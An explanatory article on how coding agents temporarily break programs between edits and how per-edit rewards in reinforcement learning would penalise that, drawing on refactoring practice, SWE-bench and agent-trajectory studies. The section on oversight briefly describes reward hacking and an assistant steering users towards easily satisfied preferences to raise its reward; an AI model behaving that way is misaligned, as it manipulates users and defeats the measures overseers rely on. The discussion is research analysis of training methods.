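# Temporary breakage in sequences of code edits, and how per-edit rewards treat it

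## Code edits as steps, and why each one is rewarded

Programmers often break a program temporarily while improving it. For example, a programmer adds a parameter to a function, and the program stops compiling because every existing call now supplies too few inputs. Four edits later, the program compiles again and is better than before. Temporary breakage consists of one or more broken states on the way to a correct program. A broken state is a version of the program that a compiler or similar checker rejects, or that fails a test an earlier version passed.

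Temporary breakage matters in AI because of how developers train language models to write code. The simplest method rewards the model once, for the finished program. Other methods also reward each edit, meaning each change to the program's files, and many of these per-edit rewards fall when an edit leaves the program broken. With such a reward, the model loses points for the first edit in the example above, even though the change as a whole is good.

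### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that act on a computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's agent, works. The surrounding software sends the model its instructions and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool call, the software runs it, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

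Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists the actions Claude Code might take, in order, when asked to fix failing tests: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Most of these actions gather information. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that works out at about 47 actions per attempt, of which only about four changed the code. When the agent finishes, it submits the files as they stand, and its patch is the difference between those files and the originals.

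Several kinds of checker can examine the code along the way, and ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* lists linters, type checkers and test suites among the tools that Codex runs. A parser checks grammar, such as whether every opening bracket has a closing one. A linter looks for likely mistakes, such as a variable that nothing uses. A type checker compares the types of input a function expects with those each call supplies. A compiler translates source code into a form the machine can run. In languages such as Java, it also parses and type-checks the code, and it produces nothing if either check fails. None of these tools runs the program, whereas a test runs part of it on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one.

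These checkers can give different results for the same edit. If an edit adds a required parameter to a function without updating the calls to it, a parser still accepts the code, but a Java compiler rejects the outdated calls. Python has no compulsory type check, so the fault stays hidden until a test runs one of those calls. "Well-formed" code therefore means code that a stated checker accepts, and the choice of checker determines how much breakage is detected.

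### The tests that decide success

Many training and evaluation tasks for coding agents come from real software projects. In SWE-bench, a widely used collection, each task pairs a problem report from an open-source project with the fix that human programmers eventually wrote. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task has some tests that fail on the original code and pass once the problem is fixed, and others that pass both before and after. Epoch AI, a research institute, calls these by their common names, fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. The agent sees neither set and succeeds only if every test in both passes.

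Fail-to-pass tests check whether the agent made the change requested in the report, and pass-to-pass tests check that what already worked still works. There are usually far more pass-to-pass tests, ten or even a hundred times as many according to Cui and colleagues. The test score is the fraction of the chosen tests that a program state passes, so it is already high before the agent makes any edits. With 100 pass-to-pass and five fail-to-pass tests, the unedited program scores about 95%, so edits can raise the score by at most five points but can lower it by as many as 95.

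The final verdict can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a curated set of 500 tasks. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 of them that one of its models did not solve consistently, and the engineers found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of those reviewed. Some tests rejected correct programs for not using a function name that the task never mentioned. The sample leaned towards hard tasks, but the flawed ones still make up about a sixth of the whole set.

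### Learning from one verdict

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, some procedure scores the attempt, and training makes the actions in better attempts more probable. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the coding task in the field's standard terms. The state consists of the current files, the problem report, and the record of everything the agent has done and seen. An action is one tool call. A trajectory, or rollout, is the whole sequence of states and actions up to the submitted program. A reward is a number that the training procedure assigns at a point in the trajectory, and the return is the total for the trajectory. The paper's basic set-up uses an outcome reward, a single reward at the end that is 1 if the final patch passes the hidden tests and 0 if it does not.

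A return means little until something gives it a scale. The usual device is to let the model attempt the same task several times (eight, in the default setting of Li and colleagues) and to compare the attempts:

advantage of a rollout = its return − the average return of its group

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. Training then makes every action in the successful attempts more likely and every action in the failed ones less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which used this group comparison to train models on mathematics, also divides the advantage by the spread of the group's rewards and assigns the result to every fragment of text in the attempt.

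The problem lies in that last step. Credit assignment decides how much of a result each earlier step is responsible for, and here every step gets an equal share. Li and colleagues point out that an advantage of this kind cannot distinguish a useful decision about where to look from a later edit that ruins the patch. In a successful attempt of 47 actions, training reinforces the four edits and the 43 other actions alike, including any mistake the agent later repaired. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, raise the same objection for trajectories of tens to hundreds of steps. Equal sharing is right on average, because over enough rollouts the useful actions appear more often in the successes. But it is slow and noisy, and every extra rollout means running a large model through another long session.

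Hard tasks add a second problem. If all eight attempts fail, every return equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing. The same happens when all eight succeed. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 47.9% of groups contained any signal during training with a pass/fail reward. The paper's own reward, which gives partial credit according to which tests a program passes, raised the figure to 75.1%. This is a good argument for finer rewards but a weaker one for rewarding each edit, because partial credit for the final program is enough to tell two failed attempts apart.

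A process reward addresses credit assignment by scoring individual steps, and a per-edit reward is a process reward whose steps are edits. In the version tested in *DeepSeekMath*, a step's advantage is the sum of the rewards for that step and all later ones. Two actions in the same trajectory can therefore have different advantages, which is impossible with a plain outcome reward.

### The argument from oversight

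The case for process rewards rests on both efficiency and AI safety. Researchers first tested the safety argument on school mathematics, where "process supervision" means judging each step of a solution and "outcome supervision" means judging only the answer.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. Models trained only on final answers and models trained to imitate complete human solutions had similar error rates, 23.5% and 22.3%. But when the final answer was correct, the answer-trained models had made a reasoning mistake in 19.8% of cases, against 11.4% for the models trained on full solutions, although the raters disagreed often enough to make both figures rough. In one solution, the model wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reached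 the correct total.

About six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) reported a much stronger result for process supervision in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions to competition problems, then trained a model on those labels to score new solutions. Picking the highest-scoring solution out of many solved 78.2% of the test problems. On recent mathematics and science exams, the same method reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% when the scorer was trained on outcomes. They attribute the advantage to credit assignment, because step labels show where a solution went wrong and not only that it did. However, they did not use these scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment shows that step labels produce a better scorer but does not test whether rewarding each step improves a model.

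Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision is safer because it rewards reasoning that people have endorsed, while outcome supervision rewards whatever produces a good result, including exploits of a faulty measure. Uesato and colleagues add an argument about tampering. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction can earn more by steering users towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its own merits, an action earns no extra reward for the change it later causes in users, so training does not favour it on that account.

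Other evidence is less encouraging. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that none of the many process rewards tested on logical and algebraic problems helped, across three model sizes. A reward that looked sensible for one kind of problem did not carry over to another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for plausible-looking steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

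### Why an edit is harder to judge than a line of proof

Steps are relatively easy to judge in mathematics. One solution that Lightman and colleagues showed their labellers goes from 5x = 2(3x − 7) to 5x = 6x − 14. Anyone can check the second line against the first, and no later line will make it false. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a study of flawed reasoning, notes that errors in mathematics are relatively unambiguous and leaves open whether process supervision will work in fields where errors are more ambiguous.

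An edit changes code and can't itself be true or false. Programmers care about how the code behaves once the work is finished. Adding a parameter to a function is a good edit if the programmer later updates the calls and a bad one if not, though the text of the edit is the same either way. *FunPRM* (2026), which scores partly written programs, identifies the lack of a true correctness score for them as a central difficulty. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, makes much the same point about intermediate steps in general.

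Even in mathematics, step labels were never purely local. Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to mark the first major mistake, defined as a step that is false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The second criterion depends on the rest of the solution. By that criterion, adding the new parameter would not count as a mistake in code, since nobody has to remove it to finish the job. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) drops the local judgement and defines the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given everything up to that point.

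Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying together the probabilities that each step is correct, so a single step with a probability near zero brings the whole score near zero. That is reasonable for a proof, where one false line can invalidate everything after it. But if each code edit were scored by whether the program compiles, the same rule would give zero to any trajectory that passed through a broken state, however good the final program.

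Developers have a strong practical reason to judge edits with compilers and tests. Lightman and colleagues needed human labellers because they saw no simple way to automate the judging of steps, but for code, compilers and tests already do this in seconds at almost no cost. However, a compiler can't check whether a person would endorse an edit, and a test measures the edit's result. A test score after each edit is therefore closer to a series of small outcome rewards than to the kind of supervision the safety argument is about. Uesato and colleagues allow for this, noting that someone who grades intermediate steps may really be grading their results. The efficiency argument thus applies fairly well to automatic per-edit rewards, while the oversight argument applies only in part.

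### Two criteria for an edit

The available checkers suggest two criteria for a good edit:

1. The edit must leave well-formed code, so that a stated parser, linter, type checker or compiler accepts the program afterwards.
2. The edit must not lower the test score, so that the program passes at least as large a fraction of the chosen tests as it did before.

An edit can meet either criterion and fail the other. Reversing a comparison in a sorting routine leaves code that compiles but sorts backwards, which only the tests will catch. An unused variable may trigger a linter warning without changing any test result. Both criteria apply to the program immediately after the edit, regardless of what the programmer is about to do next. In a compiled language, the new parameter fails both because the compiler rejects the program and, with nothing to run, the test score drops to zero.

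## Why a correct change passes through broken states

Most useful changes touch several places in a program that have to agree with one another. If a programmer edits those places one at a time, the program is partly old and partly new until the last edit. Whether it still works in the meantime depends on the change, the programming language and the sequence of edits the programmer chooses.

### A map of possible programs

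The possible versions of a program form a graph, in which a line joins two versions if a single edit turns one into the other. Only some of these versions are well-formed programs. A programmer makes a change by following lines from the current version to the finished one. Breakage is avoidable if some route between them passes only through well-formed programs, and necessary otherwise.

Often a safe route exists but is longer than the direct one. The extra length measures what it costs to avoid breakage:

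detour cost = edits on the shortest route through well-formed programs only − edits on the shortest route of any kind

The same map works for tests if the acceptable points are the programs that pass every test the original passed.

Whether a change has to break the program along the way depends heavily on how much a single edit may change. If one edit may rewrite every file, it can turn any program into any other, so breakage is never necessary. If an edit is a single typed character, almost any change breaks the program temporarily. For example, typing an opening bracket leaves it unclosed until the programmer types the closing one. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below assume that an edit changes one function or one place that uses it.

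Researchers who study automatic program repair use a similar map, in which the lines are small random changes called mutations. *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012) found large connected regions in which every program still passes its tests. But a programmer wants to reach a particular program with new behaviour, and these regions need not contain a route to it. Judging each step separately can also be misleading. *Neutrality and Epistasis in Program Space* (Renzullo, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) reports that 9% of the repairs found for one program, and 4.63% across all the programs studied, came from mutations that raised the test score through their combined effect.

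### A function with four callers

Suppose a function formats a price, and four other places in the program call it. The programmer wants to add a required parameter for the currency. On the direct route, the programmer changes the function and then updates the four callers, which takes five edits. The program stops compiling after the first edit and compiles again only after the fifth, so this route passes through four broken states.

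Changing the order of the edits does not avoid the broken states. If the programmer updates a caller first, that call supplies an input the function does not yet accept. Each of the five places is in either its old or its new form, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and the code compiles only when all five are old or all five are new. Each of the 120 possible orders therefore passes through four broken states.

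One extra edit avoids the breakage. The programmer first adds the parameter with a default value, say pounds, which the language fills in whenever a call leaves it out, so the old calls still compile and behave as before. The programmer then updates the four callers in any order and finally deletes the default, which makes the parameter required. None of these six edits breaks the code.

The detour works because it gives the function a third form, in which the parameter is optional. All 16 combinations of old and new callers compile with this form, so the callers can be edited one at a time without breaking the program. No safe route is shorter, since each caller needs one edit and the function needs two. The detour therefore adds one edit to the direct route.

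The programmer can also change all five places in a single patch. If the whole patch counts as one edit, there is no intermediate state to break.

| Route | Edits, 4 callers | Broken states, 4 callers | Edits, n callers | Broken states, n callers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the function, then each caller | 5 | 4 | n + 1 | n |
| Add a default value, update callers, remove the default | 6 | 0 | n + 2 | 0 |
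| One patch across all files | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The default value adds one edit however many callers there are, which means 20% more edits with four callers and about 1% more with a hundred.

These numbers depend on the language. Python, C++ and TypeScript have default parameter values. Java does not, but it allows two functions with the same name and different parameters, so the programmer can add the new version, switch the callers to it and delete the old version, again in six edits. C has neither feature, so a simple way is to add the new version under a temporary name and switch the callers to it. If the function must keep its original name, the programmer then updates the original, switches the callers back and deletes the temporary version. That takes 2n + 3 edits for n callers, or 11 for four.

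Whether a state counts as broken also depends on the checker. A Python parser accepts all 32 combinations of old and new code, so even the direct route has no broken states if parsing is the only check.

A checker that accepts unfinished code can make it unnecessary to pass through broken states. *Hazelnut* (Omar, Voysey and colleagues, 2016) describes an editor for a very small language in which the programmer changes the program's structure directly instead of typing text. Missing parts appear as holes. If the programmer puts a function where a number belongs, the editor wraps the function in a hole, which postpones the type check until the programmer marks that part as finished. Omar and colleagues prove that every action on a well-typed program leaves a well-typed program, and that a programmer can build any well-typed program from an empty hole. Since the programmer can also delete any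 program back to an empty hole, they can turn any well-typed program into any other without passing through an ill-typed one. However, a program with a hole is still incomplete, so a test that needs the missing part can't run it.

### Methods for avoiding breakage

The default value is a small example of parallel change, or expand-and-contract. Packt's *Parallel Change (Or Expand, Migrate, and Contract)* credits the idea to the programmer Joshua Kerievsky and divides it into three steps. A programmer adds the new version beside the old (expand), moves each user of the old version to the new one (migrate), and then deletes the old version (contract). Kerievsky (2010), in *The Limited Red Society*, presented the method as a way to reduce the time a program spends "red", with compilation errors or failing tests.

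According to Cox (2016), in *Codebase Refactoring (with help from Go)*, the method works if old and new versions can coexist in one program and converting a single use from old to new leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. Every mixture of converted and unconverted uses then works, as the 16 programs with an optional currency do. Cox finds that this gradual approach usually takes more work than changing everything at once, but the work is easier because each step is small enough to review and undo.

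*AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, includes one such task, in which a coding agent converts a small shop program from fractional currency amounts to whole cents. The agent adds a new price function and moves every caller to it. To succeed, it must also handle the old function as the task requires, and the finished program must pass the public tests and 19 hidden ones.

Branch by abstraction applies the same idea to a whole component. Hammant (2007), in *Branch by Abstraction*, imagines a team that wants to replace Hibernate, a library for storing data in a database, with a rival called iBatis. Thousands of classes might depend on Hibernate, and the team's architects might expect the program to stay broken for weeks. They would then do the work on a branch, a separate copy of the code that they merge back later. Hammant's alternative has these steps:

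1. Add a layer of code, called an abstraction, between the program and Hibernate.
2. Change every part of the program that uses Hibernate to go through the layer.
3. Build a second version of the layer that uses iBatis.
4. Switch each part of the program to the second version.
5. Delete the Hibernate version, and the layer too if it is no longer useful.

The program works throughout, so the team can release it at any stage. Other programmers can also keep working during the change. According to Trunk-Based Development's *Branch by Abstraction*, teams sometimes used to tell everyone else to take a week's holiday while a big change went in. But the team has to edit each of the n parts twice, and the whole process takes about 2n + 3 edits even if the abstraction layer stays. Hammant warns that the method is no panacea, and Fowler (2014), in *Branch By Abstraction*, adds that a team sometimes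 has to switch every part to the new component at once.

Both methods assume that the programmer knows which parts of the program depend on which. The Mikado method is a way to discover these dependencies. Ellnestam and Brolund, in *What is the Mikado Method?*, tell the programmer to write down a goal, try the change directly and see what breaks. The programmer adds each cause of breakage to a diagram as a prerequisite, undoes the attempt, and does the same for each prerequisite until one works without breaking anything.

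In the four-caller example, the programmer makes the currency parameter required, sees four calls fail, notes them down and undoes the edit. Next, the programmer updates a caller, finds that the function does not accept a currency, and undoes that edit too. The diagram now shows that the function must first accept an optional currency, so the programmer makes the six safe edits in order. Including the undos, the whole process takes ten edits and passes through two broken states. An experienced programmer would skip the experiments in a case this simple, but in a large, unfamiliar program they may be the quickest way to find a safe order.

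In Ellnestam and Brolund's experiments, the programmer breaks the code on purpose, but only in a private working copy, and restores it before going on. Their promise of major changes "without ever having a broken codebase" therefore holds for the code that the team shares. A reward for each edit would score the working copy, so it would penalize both experiments, even though they showed how to make the change safely.

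### When the detour is costly or missing

Some languages make temporary breakage worse by requiring code to handle every possible case of a type. Suppose a program has a type for payment methods (card or cash) and n modules that each list what to do for every method. If the programmer adds bank transfers to the type, all n lists become incomplete, and a compiler such as Rust's rejects them. Updating the modules first also fails, because they would refer to a payment method that does not exist yet.

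A safe route is to add a catch-all case to every module, then add bank transfers to the type, then replace each catch-all with proper handling. This adds one edit per module, so n modules take 2n + 1 edits instead of n + 1, and four modules take nine instead of five. The catch-alls also prevent the compiler from reporting a module that the programmer forgot. Until bank transfers are added to the type, the catch-alls can never run, which triggers a warning in Rust, so a checker that treats warnings as errors would reject this route as well.

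Sometimes the language offers no practical way to make a change gradually without breaking code. Cox describes how the developers of Kubernetes, a large program written in Go, wanted to move a type from one package (Go's unit for grouping code) to another. At the time, a Go type could not have two interchangeable names, so code that expected the type under its new name could not accept values under the old one. Workarounds existed for some uses of the type, but they needed two rounds of conversion, and the type had many other uses. Cox concludes that, in practice, the developers had to change everything at once or break all the code that used the type. When Go's own developers faced the same problem with the language's basic error type in 2011, they temporarily modified the compiler.

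Go 1.9 later added type aliases, which give an existing type a second name. Essential Books' *Type aliases* explains that programmers could then rename a type in stages instead of updating every package at the same time. Before Go had aliases, this kind of change required either temporary breakage or one huge patch.

Circular dependencies can also block an edit until the programmer has reorganised code elsewhere. Go does not allow two packages to depend on each other, even indirectly. In early versions, the operating-system package defined the error type, so nearly every other package depended on it, including the time package. The operating-system package therefore could not use the time package and had to store file times as plain integers. Before the developers could replace these integers with proper time values, they had to move the error type out of the operating-system package, which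 affected nearly every other package.

A single patch can be impractical when many places need updating. When Go's developers moved one type in 2009, they had to repair 43 other source files, and Cox estimates that the repairs were twenty times as large as the change itself. He has seen ratios well over 1,000 inside Google. Patches of that size are hard to prepare and review, and a colleague may add another use of the old version before the patch goes in. The last problem matters less for an agent working alone on its own copy of the code.

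Changing the format of stored data is unsafe even when all the code changes are in one patch. Suppose a program keeps each customer's full name in one field, and the new version expects separate first and last names. The new code compiles, but the existing records are still in the old format, which the compiler cannot detect because the data is not part of the source code. Copies of the old program may also still be running. Hodgson (2023), in *Expand/Contract*, notes that changing the program and the data together is the easiest solution but requires taking the system offline. In the alternative, called expand and contract, the program writes both formats while the team converts the old records, then reads only the new format, and finally stops writing the old one. Thoughtworks' *API expand-contract* (2021) reports that the pattern is familiar for databases but that few teams use it for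 APIs, the interfaces through which separate programs communicate.

In test-first development, failure is a required step. *Workflows of Refactoring* (Fowler, 2014) describes the usual cycle, in which the programmer writes a test for a feature that does not exist yet, sees it fail, writes just enough code to make it pass, and then tidies the code. The failure is useful because it shows that the test can detect when the feature is missing.

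When a programmer writes a test before the code it tests, the new test fails, but nothing that worked before has broken. How much a per-edit reward penalizes this step depends on which tests it counts. If the reward uses a fixed set of tests, the score stays the same. If it includes tests that the agent writes, a program that passed 100 out of 100 tests now passes 100 out of 101, and the score falls by about one percentage point. In a compiled language, the score can fall much further, because a test that calls a function that does not exist yet will not compile, which can stop the whole test suite from running. The programmer can avoid this by first adding an empty version of the function, but the new test will still fail until the function is implemented.

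### Do good engineers need to break code?

Many programmers would object that breakage is mostly a sign of poor technique. In an article on refactoring (improving the structure of code without changing its behaviour), Thoughtworks says that "the system needs to be kept working the whole time", with every test passing after each small step. On this view, a reward that penalises broken states teaches good habits.

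The objection is right about many ordinary changes. The default value adds only one edit, and small safe steps also make it much easier to back out if a change gets out of hand, as the programmer Mark Needham observes in notes on Kerievsky's talk (2010). Much breakage also comes from simple mistakes rather than from the need to pass through an intermediate state. In *Trellis*, Du, Ou and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which coding agents introduced a compiler error and later fixed it. In 40–60% of them, changes within the original edit would have been enough to fix the error.

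Safe steps may be especially valuable for agents, which often stop too early. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) tested agents on large refactoring tasks and found that their main failure was incomplete work. They often edited the central files correctly but missed other places that needed the same change. In the currency example, an agent that stops after updating two callers leaves a program that does not compile if it took the direct route, but a working program with some cleanup left if it used a default value.

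But the rule that code must always work usually applies to commits, the versions that programmers save to a project's history, and one commit can contain many edits. Programmers sometimes break the rule even in commits. *An Empirical Study of Quick Remedy Commits* (Wen, Nagy and colleagues, 2020) examined 458 commits that developers made within five minutes of an earlier one to correct or complete it. Some repaired references that a renaming had broken. The sample included only commits whose messages mentioned the previous commit, so the study does not show how common such errors are. Kerievsky's own aim was to limit red periods, and Needham reports that he accepted that a single leap can make sense when the risk is low.

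Skilled programmers also break code deliberately, because the errors are informative. Schwab (2023), in *Three-Step Lifted Interfaces*, gives an example in Go. A program has a type called Logger, which writes messages to a file, and the programmer wants the program's functions to accept other kinds of logger too. Schwab renames the type without updating any of the code that uses it, so every reference to Logger fails. Schwab then defines a general interface under the old name, which repairs all the functions that receive a logger. Only the places that create a logger still fail, and the compiler lists them. The programmer could avoid the breakage by introducing the interface under a new name and converting the functions one by one, but a large program might have hundreds of them.

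The currency example involves the same trade-off. On the direct route, the compiler lists every outdated caller after the first edit. With a default value, a forgotten caller still compiles and keeps showing pounds, and the compiler reports it only when the programmer deletes the default. Du and colleagues' tool checks an agent's code as the agent writes it, but allows for deliberate breakage by tolerating some errors that look like the result of unfinished work. They point out that an agent may update the code that uses something before adding its declaration, and that requiring every edit to compile can hinder such a change.

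## How often developers and coding agents break code on the way

A penalty for breakage would hardly matter if programs rarely broke between edits, but how often they break is hard to establish. Programmers usually commit a version only once it works, so the project's history omits the states in between. Coding agents leave a full record of their edits, but even a study of 154,000 such records compared the code with finished patches and did not compile each version.

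### Failed builds

The best evidence about programmers at work comes from *Programmers' Build Errors* (Seo, Sadowski and colleagues, 2014), a study of 26.6 million builds that thousands of Google developers ran over nine months. A build turns source code into a runnable program. It fails if the compiler rejects the code, or if the build system cannot find something the code depends on, such as a library.

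*Why Software Builds Fail* (itwbennett, 2014), a post on the technology site Slashdot, summarises the findings. Most errors involved dependencies. C++ code produced more errors than Java code, but its errors were easier to fix. Experienced developers' builds failed about as often as those of inexperienced developers. This counts somewhat against the view that breakage is mainly a sign of poor technique, since technique should improve with practice.

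One of the study's authors, writing as "Afty", explained in a comment under the post that the builds were work in progress. Code that Google's developers had finished and shared almost always built cleanly. Afty did not consider the failures bad in themselves, and called it "perfectly fine" to change a function's inputs, compile, and use the errors to find the calls that need fixing. That is the direct route in the currency example. Many of the dependency errors arose in a similar way. At Google, a programmer who starts using a library must also list it in a separate build file, and the build fails until the two files match.

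In later data on Java builds at Google, about 26% of the builds that developers started from the command line failed, compared with 3% of those they started inside a code editor. Developers spent 47% of all repair time on errors about a name that the compiler could not find, the kind of error an unfinished rename produces.

The gap between 26% and 3% probably arises in part because modern editors flag many errors during typing, so programmers fix them before building. The gap also shows how much the rate depends on when people build. In the currency example, a programmer who makes all five edits before compiling records no failures, while one who compiles after every edit records four. The program passes through the same four broken states either way. A per-edit reward checks the code after every edit, so rates per build may be a poor estimate of how often it would find broken code.

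Editor logs can fill some of the gaps between commits. *Revisiting “Programmers’ Build Errors” in the Visual Studio Context* (Rabbani, Harvey and colleagues, 2018) repeated the Google study using records of programmers' actions in Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming environment. But this study also relied on builds, so it missed broken states that nobody tried to build. To count broken states directly, researchers would have to store the files after every edit and compile each version.

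### Broken versions in project histories

In *There and Back Again*, Tufano, Palomba and colleagues tried to compile every saved version of 100 Java projects from the Apache Software Foundation, 219,395 versions in total. In the average project, only 38% of the versions compiled.

Most of the failures behind that figure came from missing dependencies, so it does not measure temporary breakage. In 58% of cases the build tool could not find or download something the program needed. Errors in compiling the code itself accounted for only 4%. In the Oltu project, for example, 193 consecutive versions failed because of a bad reference to a library for secure logins. Tufano and colleagues could not tell whether the reference had been wrong from the start or had worked for years before going out of date.

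In a 2020 replication, researchers tried again to compile the versions from 79 of the projects. Only 64% of those that had compiled in the original study still did, although their source code had not changed. In both studies, compile errors stopped fewer than 3% of these versions. This figure is an uncertain estimate of how many were broken when the developers saved them, because a build that stops at a missing library never reaches the compiler, so any errors in the code stay hidden.

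Saved versions leave out most temporary breakage because they contain only what developers didn't fix before saving. As Tufano and colleagues point out, a developer may go through several failed builds before saving a version that compiles. Of the 458 quick repairs that Wen and colleagues classified, 165 supplied something missing from the previous commit, 68 fixed build problems and 58 undid the previous commit. Wen and colleagues were surprised to find references broken by renaming, because modern editors can update every reference automatically.

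### Measuring an agent's distance from a solution

Agents are easier to study because software records everything they do. In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) analysed about 154,000 attempts by 38 models at four collections of tasks. For the SWE-bench tasks, they reconstructed the project's files after each edit and measured how far the files were from a known correct patch.

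They treat a patch as a set of changed lines, in which a replaced line counts twice, once as a deletion and once as an addition. The measure is then:

solution distance = 1 − the largest share of any known correct patch that the agent's current changes contain

The distance is 1 before the agent has changed anything and 0 once its changes include a whole correct patch. Extra lines, such as comments, do not increase the distance.

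Most tasks have more than one right answer, so Gupta and colleagues collected many correct patches for comparison from the attempts that passed the tests. Each task in SWE-bench Verified had 105 attempts, and at least one succeeded for 474 of the 500 tasks. For the other 26, they used the human programmers' fix. In one attempt at a task from Django, a framework for building websites, three successive edits reduced the distance from 1 to 0.67, then 0.5, then 0.

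The distance can also rise, if the agent removes or rewrites lines that belonged to a correct patch. At any moment it therefore has two parts:

solution distance = smallest distance so far + backtracking

Suppose an agent reaches a distance of 0.4 and then deletes some of its work, which raises the distance to 0.7. The smallest distance so far is still 0.4, so backtracking is 0.3. Backtracking returns to zero once the distance is back down to 0.4.

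Two models with the same success rate can backtrack by very different amounts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 80.8% of SWE-bench Verified. Opus wrote the patch in a single edit in 70% of its runs and Gemini in 77%, which left no half-finished patch to penalise. Average backtracking peaked at 0.014 for Opus and 0.047 for Gemini. At that peak, Gemini's runs had lost an average of about 5% of a correct patch that they had previously written. Most runs had little or nothing to lose, so the average must come from a minority with much larger losses. For example, it would be 5% if one run in 20 threw away a complete patch and the rest lost nothing.

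The share of edits that moved away from a solution varies even more. Gupta and colleagues counted only edits that changed the distance to a solution, and only in successful runs. Of these edits, 14.2% increased the distance for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 9.4% for Opus 4.6 and 1.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. If every step away from a solution were penalized, Gemini's edits would therefore be penalized about eleven times as often as GPT-5.4's, although the two models succeed almost equally often (GPT-5.4 solved 80.2% of the tasks).

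Many patches take a single edit partly because the tasks are small. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reference patches for SWE-bench Verified and a multilingual collection change only 1.4 files and 2.1 functions on average. But larger tasks do not always bring more backtracking. Gupta and colleagues found almost no backtracking by GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.7 on Deep-SWE, where the repairs are much bigger.

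### Why low backtracking can hide broken code

Solution distance compares text, so it can fall steadily while the program does not compile. In the currency example, suppose the only known correct patch replaces one line in the function and one in each of the four callers. That makes ten changed lines, five removed and five added.

| Edits made | Direct route: distance | Direct route: compiles? | Default-value route: distance | Default-value route: compiles? |
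|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | yes | 1.0 | yes |
| 1 | 0.8 | no | 0.9 | yes |
| 2 | 0.6 | no | 0.7 | yes |
| 3 | 0.4 | no | 0.5 | yes |
| 4 | 0.2 | no | 0.3 | yes |
| 5 | 0.0 | yes | 0.1 | yes |
| 6 | – | – | 0.0 | yes |

Neither route involves backtracking, but the direct one passes through four broken states. After each of the first four edits, the direct route is also closer to the solution than the safe one. An agent can also backtrack without breaking the build, for instance by restoring the original files.

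The measure also treats a correct fix that nobody else wrote as far from any solution until the agent completes it. Gupta and colleagues chose to ignore one kind of deliberate detour, in which an agent sets its changes aside, runs the tests on the original code and then restores the changes.

Their results therefore show how often agents undo progress, not how often they break code. Agents do introduce compiler errors and repair them later, as in the cases that Du and colleagues examined, but those cases were selected for containing such errors and so give no overall rate. Researchers could measure that rate by running a compiler and the tests on the reconstructed files after each edit.

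### Useful detours and lost solutions

Some backtracking is useful. Gupta and colleagues describe a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on Astropy, a software library for astronomers. Its first edit solved the task, reducing the distance from 1 to 0. The agent then tried a harder case, got a suspicious result, and restored the original file to investigate, which returned the distance to 1. Comparing the two versions led it to a second, unrelated bug. It fixed that bug and then reapplied its first fix.

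Restoring the file counts as breaking the program under the test criterion, because a test that had started to pass failed again. Restoring it also led to a better final program, with two bugs fixed instead of one. But the hidden tests did not require the second fix, so the agent would have earned the same outcome reward by stopping after its first edit.

Another run started similarly but ended in failure. Gemini 3 Flash, working on a Django task, began with an edit that exactly matched a common correct patch. Its next edit replaced this with longer and mostly different code, which raised the distance from 0 to 0.92. Three more edits failed to restore the solution, and the agent submitted a wrong program. After the second edit, the two runs had the same test history, in which a working solution was followed by a broken one. A reward based only on the test results up to that point would therefore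 be the same for the useful experiment and the mistake.

Kim and colleagues tried to find out how often agents lose a solution this way. They examined 914 failed attempts on SWE-bench Verified by models using SWE-Agent, a program that connects a model to coding tools. In each attempt, the agent had changed the right functions but submitted a wrong patch. They attributed 39.7% of the failures to what they call Coherence Collapse, meaning that the agent reached the right code and then overwrote it or kept rewriting it.

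The evidence for the two patterns within this group differs in strength:

- In 29.1% of the failures, the agent edited the right file at least three times and none of those edits survived in the final patch. This shows a lot of rewriting, but any or all of the discarded edits may have been wrong.
- In 10.6%, or 97 attempts, an earlier edit shared more than half its text with the reference patch, and a later edit then overwrote or damaged it.

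In five of the 97 attempts, the earlier edit was identical to the reference patch. Kim and colleagues resubmitted those five edits, and all passed the full set of tests. In another 25 attempts, the earlier edit was close to the reference. Proven cases of an agent discarding a finished solution are therefore about 0.5% of the 914 failures, or about 3% with the near matches included. The labels came from fixed rules, but a second researcher who labelled 100 of the failures agreed on the broad category 90% of the time. The figures cover only SWE-Agent, and agents may edit differently with other tools.

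Kim and colleagues found more of the repeated rewriting in longer attempts. But the 97 cases in which agents damaged nearly correct code were no more common in long attempts than in short ones.

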